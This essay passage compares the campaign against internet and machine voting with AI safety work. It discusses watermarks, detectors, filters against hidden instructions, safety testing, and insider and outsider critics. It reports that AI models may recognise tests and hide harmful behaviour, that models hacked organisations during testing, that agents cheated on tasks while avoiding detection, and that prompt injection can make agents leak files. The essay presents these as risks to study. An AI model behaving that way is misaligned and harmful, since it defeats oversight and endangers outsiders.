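This arrangement gives critics much of what American researchers had to fight for. They can read the code, publish what they find and expect the government to act on it. Defenders can point to years of hostile inspection, which is better evidence than a vendor's assurance or an attack lasting a few days, as in Washington, D.C. But the critics' work can also make a system look approved. Haines told Hosking, who profiled him for the Australian National University, that academics on the whole still see online voting as "an unsolved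 problem". He also said that AI was now finding real bugs in voting systems and inventing others, so any government that invites reports will need people who can tell the real bugs from the invented ones.

Tufekci raised a more fundamental objection, that "trusting the experts isn't supposed to be how voting works". Swiss voters can compare their own codes, but very few can judge the proof that the count is right, and more reviews will not change that.

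### The votes Basel could not open

Reviewing the software did not prevent a failure in March 2026. On March 5, three days before a national vote, Basel-Stadt told the federal government that it might not be able to decrypt its electronic ballots. The USB sticks needed to open the electronic ballot box did not work. About 10,300 citizens living abroad and 30 voters with disabilities could vote online there, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). In the end, 2,048 votes were lost.

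Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt* reported the canton's assurance that Swiss Post's system was not involved and that there was no sign of manipulation. Swissinfo reported that prosecutors nevertheless opened an investigation into possible electoral fraud, and Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026) asked whether sabotage was possible. A faulty stick is the simpler explanation, and so far there is no public evidence of anything worse. But it mattered little to Christine D'Souza, a former Basel politician in France, whether the stick or the voting system had failed. She stood outside the city hall with a sign that read "My vote doesn't count". Mailed ballots can be lost too, but one broken component rarely destroys two thousand of them.

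One affected voter filed a formal complaint, and the cantonal government accepted that the failure had violated her political rights. She then went to the Federal Supreme Court to make the government address whether officials had been careless. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reported that the court declined to hear the case because she had already won the finding she asked for. Basel-Stadt's trials remain suspended.

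Five other cantons offered online voting on November 29, 2026, and all five called it a success. Neuchâtel took part for the first time since the 2019 pause. Of the 19,115 people registered there for online voting, 51 percent used it, while overall turnout was 42 percent. People who register are probably keener to vote anyway, so the gap doesn't show that online voting raises turnout. Graubünden plans to extend online voting from 28 to 48 of its 100 municipalities in February, which would give about two thirds of its voters access. Geneva wants to resume online voting in June 2027, according to Netzwoche's *Genf steht vor E-Voting-Comeback* (2026).

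### Three places that stopped

The Netherlands and Germany gave up voting computers in polling places, which differ from internet voting but raised the same question of whether anyone could check the count. In 2006 nearly all Dutch voters used such machines. Rop Gonggrijp, a hacker and entrepreneur, started a campaign called "We do not trust voting computers", whose members bought some machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. They showed on national television that they could replace the program in minutes. They also picked up radio signals from the machines that could reveal a vote from several metres away. The government barred one manufacturer's machines shortly before that November's election, withdrew the rules for approving the rest in 2007 and returned to paper ballots marked in red pencil. It also dropped an internet voting system that about 20,000 Dutch voters abroad had used in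 2006, after researchers found weaknesses in it.

About two million Germans also voted on Nedap machines in the 2005 federal election. Ulrich Wiesner, a software specialist, and his father, a political scientist, challenged the result. In March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge. The court let the 2005 result stand because nobody had shown that the machines had miscounted. It still allowed computers that met the new standard, for example by keeping a paper record, but Germany went back to counting paper ballots by hand.

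New South Wales stopped using internet voting after its system failed during an election. In 2015, while people were voting, Halderman and Teague found that an outside server connected to the voting website used weak encryption that let an attacker change votes. The electoral commission fixed the problem after about 66,000 people had voted. It kept the system then, and again after the Swiss findings in 2019. In the local elections of December 2021, the system could not handle the demand, and some voters never received their login numbers. The commission concluded that this might have changed the result in three council contests. It asked the state's Supreme Court to void them, and voters had to vote again. The state did not use the system at its next general election.

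### Why the outcomes differed

| Place | Who could inspect | Who could stop it | What voters had instead | What counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (SERVE) | Reviewers invited by the Pentagon | One deputy defense secretary | Mailed ballots | Votes that someone could change unnoticed |
| Estonia | Observers, auditors and readers of the published code | Parliament, or the Supreme Court after a complaint | Paper ballots, still in use | Breaches of election law |
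| Switzerland | Anyone, plus commissioned experts | The federal government, a canton or Swiss Post | Mostly postal voting | A false proof of the count, and ballots nobody could open |
| Netherlands | Campaigners who bought machines | The national government | Pencil and paper | Replaceable software and leaking radio signals |
| Germany | Official testers; the public had little access | The Constitutional Court | Pencil and paper | A count that citizens could not check themselves |
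| New South Wales | Reviewers, and outsiders studying the public website | The electoral commission, or a court after the vote | Polling places and mail | People who could not vote |

Better inspection did not always lead to abolition, since Switzerland has the most open system and is expanding it. The German court, by contrast, needed no demonstrated flaw to rule against voting machines. Openness mattered most where a government had agreed in advance to stop the system if inspections produced certain findings.

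Campaigners got the clearest results where a single body could decide for everyone and would hear their case, as with the Pentagon, the Dutch government, the German court, and the Estonian court on voting by phone. No single body decides for the American states, which helps explain why email voting continues there more than twenty years after the SERVE critics won. Central control can also keep a system going, as it has in Estonia.

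How much a ban would burden voters depended partly on the alternative. The Dutch and Germans could switch to hand-counted paper without making voting much harder. An Estonian government that ended online voting would take away the method half its voters chose. In Switzerland the usual alternative is voting by post, which has its own secrecy problems, so online voting looks less risky than it would if the alternative were a polling place.

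What each place counted as a failure probably mattered most. Better cryptography could not meet the German standard if voters still had to rely on experts to interpret it. In New South Wales, two security warnings changed little, but a crash that left people unable to vote ended the system, much as breakdowns in polling places prompted California to act in 2004.

Being small does not by itself make online voting safe in Estonia or Switzerland. Estonia borders Russia, and in 2007 floods of hostile traffic hit its government, banks and newspapers. Estonia's identity cards and Switzerland's code sheets address some of the American objections, but few American states could copy either quickly. Neither country has refuted the critics' main finding, that the authorities don't control the computers people vote on. Estonia accepts that risk, and Switzerland is trying to reduce it with paper codes.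 American officials rejected the risk for the general public but accept it for the voters whose alternatives are worst.

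## What the history suggests for AI safety researchers

Like the critics of internet voting, AI safety researchers argue against popular fixes that they think cannot work, but few writers have compared the two groups' positions. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, drew lessons for AI from computer security as a whole and mentioned elections only in passing. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compared attacks on AI systems with older attacks on software. Except where a writer is named, the comparisons with voting below are therefore inferences from the campaign's history.

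Hall and colleagues describe another popular fix that failed. Companies and governments wanted to publish data about people without exposing anyone, so they removed the names and treated the result as safe. They put census records and Netflix viewing histories online this way. From the late 1990s on, researchers matched such records to real people. Some experts had voiced doubts earlier, but organisations took the danger seriously only after seeing working attacks, and nobody could take back the data already online. No technique has given perfect anonymity, but researchers developed a mathematical definition, differential privacy, that lets them calculate certain risks of identification and weigh them against the usefulness of the data.

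The voting campaign went through similar stages. General warnings did little until someone broke into a machine. The definition of software independence outlasted the arguments about particular products. Georgia's shuffled ballot records failed in much the same way as the Netflix data.

### Four questions about a disputed fix

Much of the argument about voting came down to four questions, which also apply to proposed fixes for AI:

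1. Does the flaw lie in one product or in the whole type? A vendor can repair a product, as Diebold kept saying it had. The SERVE critics got further by arguing that every system running on voters' own computers shared the weakness.
2. Would anyone see a failure? If an attack leaves no trace, a clean record is weak evidence of safety.
3. Is there a working substitute? Counties had to buy something, and the critics could name scanners that cost about the same as touchscreens.
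4. Who can refuse the fix? One Pentagon official could stop SERVE, but no single official can end email voting in the states.

### Detectors and watermarks

Schools, publishers and governments often want to know whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. A detector is a program that guesses from the style. A watermark is a pattern the AI system puts into its choice of words.

A language model writes roughly a word at a time, and at many points several words would do. In one common design, the system uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into halves before each choice, then favours words from one half. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. The table shows how this works for a 200-word text if the system picks a favoured word three times in four.

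| Text of 200 words | Favoured words, on average | Chance that an unmarked text has as many |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 100 | about half |
| Marked and left alone | 150 | less than one in a billion |
| Marked, then reworded until two fifths still carries the mark | 120 | about 3 in 1,000 |

A school that accused everyone who scored 120 or more would catch about half the students who had reworded their essays this way. It would also accuse nearly 30 of every 10,000 students who had written their own essays.

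Defenders of watermarks can reply that many people who submit AI text won't bother to disguise it, and that a watermark catches them almost without error. Google DeepMind tested its watermark, SynthID, on nearly 20 million replies from its Gemini system in 2024 and found that users rated marked and unmarked replies about equally. Detectors have also improved, so the claim that they don't work relies on old evidence. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because it was too inaccurate, but two years later the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that one commercial detector made almost no mistakes on passages of medium length or longer.

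All watermarks share the remaining weakness. Someone can reword a text without changing its meaning, and Google itself warns that thorough rewriting or translation greatly lowers its detector's confidence. People can also run a freely available model on their own computers without the watermark. The authorities do not control those computers, just as election offices do not control the laptops people vote on.

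Failures are also hard to detect. An AI-written essay that gets through looks like any other essay. A student wrongly accused by AI-detection software knows about the mistake but may be unable to prove it, much like a voter whose ballot check fails. Non-native English speakers may be wrongly accused more often. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors, on average, mislabeled more than half of a set of essays by non-native speakers as AI-written.

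Some governments now require AI providers to mark their output. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study the governor had requested, that California would require large providers to include digital watermarks from 2026. The California rule covers images, video and audio but not plain text, where marks are easiest to remove. The European Union's AI Act covers text too, but only as far as marking is technically feasible. Because of these laws, much ordinary AI output will probably be labelled. But they will do little against someone who wants to deceive, and the public may come to assume that unmarked material is genuine.

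Schools have a fairly good substitute for detectors, because teachers can ask for drafts, have students write in class or question them about their work. News organisations can cryptographically sign their own photographs and articles, which proves where they came from without anyone having to identify fakes. Anonymous posts have no comparable check. Schools can also decline to use detectors, so the school dispute is the easiest of the three to act on locally. A detector's result seems to be enough reason to talk to a student, but not enough to decide a charge against her.

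### Filters against hidden instructions

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as answering email or booking travel. While it works, it reads text written by strangers, who can hide instructions in it. Developers respond by training the model to ignore such instructions or adding a filter that looks for them.

Defenders of filters can fairly say that they cost little, stop crude attempts and are only one layer of protection. People keep using spam filters even though some spam gets through. Diebold made a similar argument about locks and seals, which was also reasonable as long as the other layers worked.

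Williams-King and colleagues traced the flaw to language models receiving their owner's instructions and a stranger's text as the same type of input, with no strict boundary between them. They compared this with a class of software bugs that let an attacker's data take control of a program. Decades of patches did not end those bugs, and programmers avoid them most reliably by using programming languages that rule them out. Defences for AI have generally stopped the attacks their designers had in mind better than later ones.

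Whether anyone would notice a failure depends on what the agent can do. If it pays the wrong person, the owner can find the payment on her bank statement. If it sends a confidential file to a stranger and then completes its task, she may never learn of it.

The best available substitute is to limit the damage. An agent that reads strangers' messages can work without access to confidential files, or ask its owner before it sends anything. These limits make the agent less useful, and vendors will be tempted to cite the filter as a reason to drop them. The stricter test suggested by Rivest and Wack's definition is whether a hidden instruction that gets past the filter could cause harm that nobody can detect or undo. A company buying an agent could insist on that test without waiting for a law, but the people whose messages are in the company's inbox could not.

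### A passed safety test

AI companies test their most capable models before release and publish some of the results. Researchers disagree about whether passing these tests proves that a model is safe. Few object to the tests themselves, which find real problems and are often the only evidence anyone has.

A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 uses has only about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 test runs without a failure, so 3,000 clean runs are good evidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. But if people use the model a million times a day, a rate just below that would still mean nearly 1,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in testing.

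Williams-King and colleagues thought testers could not be sure of seeing everything a capable model can do. Malicious software often checks whether it is running on an analyst's test computer and hides its harmful behavior if it is, and a capable model could do the same. Rivest had made almost the same objection to parallel testing of voting machines.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model would do serious harm in use, and that a test would expose such a model 80 percent of the time. A pass should then lower that estimate to about 2 percent. If a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and then behaves well, the test exposes it only 40 percent of the time, and a pass lowers the estimate only to about 6 percent. The test is still worth running, but a pass is much weaker evidence than the company's announcement may suggest.

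Tests can also cause harm. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) listed several cases that companies had disclosed. Anthropic's models hacked into three organisations during testing, Google's Gemini hacked three companies in a test of its cybersecurity skills, and OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without any human telling them to. Like SERVE, which would have tested its security on real votes, these tests put outsiders at risk without asking them.

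Nothing fully replaces a safety test, but developers can rely less on one. They can keep a model off the internet while they test it, monitor it after release and state what the test did not cover. Hall and colleagues particularly recommend the last step. Security engineers write down which threats a system is not designed to withstand, whereas AI developers mostly describe what their models do well. A list of the threats Voatz was not designed to withstand would have helped the officials who relied on its early security assessments.

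### Access for outside testers

Voting researchers could take apart a second-hand machine, but they needed permission to test an internet voting server. Most leading AI models are more like the server, because they run on the company's own computers. Anyone can examine a downloadable model, but its developer can answer, as Diebold did, that its newest product is different.

Hall and colleagues reported that many prominent AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the testing needed to find flaws. Developers have also told some researchers to remove parts of their findings. Security researchers faced similar treatment for decades before companies began to invite reports of flaws and pay for them, and some researchers still face it. Bommasani and colleagues recommended "safe harbors", rules that protect outsiders who test a system in good faith. The 2015 copyright exemption protected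 people who tested voting machines they had bought, but not people who tested live servers. An AI rule modelled on it would miss most of the systems that matter unless it also covered testing through the company's own service.

The right to publish matters as much as access. According to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold*, Anthropic and OpenAI told British lawmakers in October 2026 that voluntary pledges were not enough, while Reuters reported that both companies had sought control over what their evaluators publish. A company has legitimate reasons to read a draft, such as removing details that would help an attacker. But if it can also remove the conclusions, officials cannot tell an independent evaluation from company publicity. The SERVE reviewers refused to promise silence and still got access, so evaluators should probably settle their right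 to publish before they start, while the company still wants their name on the work.

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. In November, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described the company's new evaluators as "somewhat embedded". Evaluators who work inside a company can see things that outsiders can't learn from a published model. They may also grow close to the people they are judging and fear losing their place. California addressed these risks in 2007 by having the state choose the reviewers, require the vendors' cooperation and publish the results.

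AI researchers who find a flaw also have a harder time deciding whom to tell. If a voting machine has a bug, the vendor and the election offices need to know. Hall and colleagues point out that if a model can reveal private information from its training text, the developer, the data's owner and the people it describes all have an interest, and their interests may conflict. The flaw may also have no quick fix, and Hall and colleagues cite Sam Marks's suggestion that AI may be closer to biosecurity for this reason. If so, the rule that researchers publish everything after a short delay would need exceptions like the one Hursti made when he withheld details of a flaw that Diebold could not easily fix.

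### Working for the companies they judge

The four SERVE critics had inside access to the system, but none of them worked for Accenture. In AI, many of the people with the best knowledge of the most capable systems work for the companies that build them, and often own shares in those companies.

Jacob Coxon gave up that position on September 9, 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both of "playing with our lives", as AFP reported in BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). He left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Antonin's *Good people refuse to do bad things* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (making AI systems act as intended), publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger believed Anthropic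 was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Addressing the researchers he had trained, he admitted he had once believed what he needed to believe to continue his own work. He granted that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough. He also rejected the companies' argument that they must win that race against China or one another.

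Bengio has a personal interest, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI and needs staff. He disclosed this in the appeal, whereas Rubin failed to disclose his interest in VoteHere in 2003.

Others disagree about what a worried researcher should do. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against joining the leading companies even for safety work, because their main product is research that makes AI more capable. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, instead joined Anthropic to help design the character of its models. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, described leaving for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. He thought competition pushed every company to invest too little in safety.

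The best evidence for staying at an AI company comes from Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they had followed the company's norms at the time, and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their side of the dispute, but their account of their work shows what insiders can do. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and without someone in that role, outside investigators would have found it much harder to understand what happened. The three urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission, and did not tell them to leave.

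If everyone who worried about safety followed Bengio's advice, the companies would have fewer employees willing to object or to answer outsiders' questions. But the firings also show that an insider's influence lasts only as long as the employer allows. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argued that the field needs both insiders and public critics but drifts towards the companies, partly because young researchers hesitate to criticise them. He pointed out that the largest funder of AI safety work had never directly funded campaigns for a pause.

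The voting history supports Douglas's view that people are needed outside the companies. Nearly all the findings that changed policy came from people who could publish without a vendor's permission, most of whom had university posts. In AI, fewer such posts come with access to the most advanced models. Benton's choice comes closest to the voting researchers' position, provided that METR can say no to the companies it examines.

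### Joint statements

In 2026, AI researchers signed two large letters, each with its own strength. One of them, *Pacing the Frontier*, was written by employees of the leading companies and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI progress. ACS's *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data* reported more than 1,250 signatures, and the number later passed 1,300. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. The voting campaign had no comparable support from industry employees, as Diebold's engineers did not sign Dill's petition in the hundreds. Warnings are hard to dismiss as the complaints of rivals when they come from people who would lose money if regulators acted on them.

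Some commentators dismiss warnings about AI risk as a way for companies to advertise their products or keep out competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answered that researchers outside the companies are just as concerned, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority.

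More than 400 scientists signed the second letter, published on October 13. David Lie of the University of Toronto told BetaKit that he and his colleagues drafted it after talking with people in both AI and computer security (Riehl 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The signers asked developers to keep models capable of hacking disconnected from the internet during testing. They also wanted an international body to set containment standards, record every failure and eventually make the reports public.

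This letter follows the pattern of Dill's petition more closely. It concerns a specific failure and proposes something a company can do immediately. *Pacing the Frontier* has more signatures but asks for tools that its signers say do not yet exist, so an official who agrees with it may still not know what to do next.

### Standards bodies

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Baker reviewed sixty years of attempts to set security standards and test computers against them. He called the approach "at best a partial success" but knew of nothing better.

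The Election Assistance Commission took until 2021 to require software independence in its voting standards and until 2025 to certify a system that had it. An AI standard that took as long would describe models that nobody uses any more. Researchers could ask for rules about properties, such as "no single hidden instruction can cause an irreversible action", which would stay relevant longer than a list of approved filters. The laboratories that used to test voting systems are also a warning, because the vendors paid them and received their reports.

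Standards bodies can also work in the open. Hall and colleagues describe how NIST, the federal standards agency, chooses new encryption methods through a competition with several rounds. Entrants must publish their full designs, and anyone may attack them. NIST has invited similar public comment on AI, and critics could press for such contests for filters and watermarks, with prizes for breaking them.

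Bommasani and colleagues recommended that developers and users report harmful incidents to the government, partly because even well-designed safety rules will miss some problems. The October letter called for similar reporting internationally. Elections could have benefited from such a system too, to collect reports of the odd voting machine behaviour that Dill described to the Senate in 2005.

### There is no paper ballot for AI

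The comparison is weakest when critics are asked for an alternative. Voting critics could tell officials to use paper, which was cheap, familiar and older than the machines, but someone who shows that a safety test proves little can't point to an older way of making a superhuman system safe. Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the companies admit the risk of catastrophe "yet offer no convincing technical solutions".

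The closest equivalent to a paper trail may be the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which researchers read for signs of trouble. Korbak and colleagues warned that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable record and asked companies not to develop models that nobody can monitor. A voter can compare a paper ballot with her own intention, but because the model writes its own record, researchers have to trust that it reflects what the model is doing. The written reasoning is therefore more like the printout from a paperless voting machine, which repeats whatever is in the machine's memory. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio described agents that had cheated on their tasks while trying to avoid detection.

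A critic who wins the technical argument but has no substitute to offer may only persuade officials to accept an imperfect fix because the alternative is nothing. With AI, the remaining options are to use the system for less, keep people in charge of important decisions or not release it, and each is a bigger sacrifice than voting on paper. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* estimated that robust containment would probably take years to develop and that more models would escape in the meantime unless companies slowed down.

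AI critics have one advantage over voting critics, who spent years answering the objection that nobody had shown tampering in a real election. AI companies have disclosed break-ins by their own models, and visible failures moved officials in California faster than laboratory studies did. But the disclosures cover only the failures that somebody noticed.

### The experts disagree more

Computer scientists nearly all agreed on internet voting because the claim was narrow: malicious software can change a vote on a voter's own computer. Even the people building SERVE accepted this. AI researchers are arguing about how systems that don't exist yet will behave. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that experts disagree on how likely the severe harms are. The 2024 survey also suggests disagreement, since over half the researchers put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more and a large minority put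 it lower.

People who disagree a great deal about extinction can still agree on smaller claims, such as that a watermark will not survive rewriting, or that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Joint statements about such claims would probably persuade more officials than statements about extinction, though they would leave out why many signers care.

Hall and colleagues add a technical difference. Security researchers want designs published because a sound design stays secure after publication, but some parts of an AI system lose their value when outsiders know them. If a company publishes the exact score it uses to judge a model, people will optimize for it. Published test questions can end up in the next model's training data. California could publish its reviewers' findings about a voting machine without making the review useless, but AI evaluators may have to keep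 some tests secret, and then the public has to trust them.

### The developers choose the fix

A voting-machine company needed a state's approval and a county's money, but AI developers mostly decide for themselves which safeguards to use and when a test result is good enough. In September 2026, Jasper Jackson of the newsletter *Transformer* thought that scrapping OpenAI's Astra 6.1 model looked right but that OpenAI should not be the one to decide.

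This means critics often have no Kevin Shelley or Debra Bowen to persuade. They have to convince the company, its customers or a legislature that has not yet given anyone the power to say no. Critics of paperless voting machines faced a similar problem in Congress, which never passed Holt's bills. But they could still turn to the 50 states, and a county could use paper on its own.

A county that bought the wrong voting machine kept it for about ten years, whereas an AI company can change or withdraw a model within days. A researcher with a good finding and a sympathetic contact at the company may therefore get a fix sooner than any voting critic did. But the company can undo the fix just as quickly, without telling anyone.

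### Forecasts age badly

The "no foreseeable technology" forecast about internet voting has held up, but AI researchers have less reason to trust such a forecast about their own field. Bengio wrote in his October appeal that when ChatGPT came out in 2022, he realised that AI was much more advanced than he and many others in the field had assumed.

That surprise was about AI's capabilities, and progress in capabilities does not guarantee progress in safety. But a critic who claims that no detector will ever recognise AI-written text, or that no filter will ever work, risks being surprised in the same way. Detectors have already improved enough since 2023 to embarrass some of the people who dismissed them.

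Claims about what defenders cannot control will probably hold up longer than claims about what technology cannot do. A better detector will not make someone use a model that leaves a watermark, just as better cryptography did not give election officials control over voters' computers. For other claims, it is safer to say there is "no known method," especially with a list of what a method would have to do, as in Dill's 2008 statement. For a filter, the list might say that it must withstand attackers who know how it works and have months to adapt, and that its owner must be able to tell when it fails.
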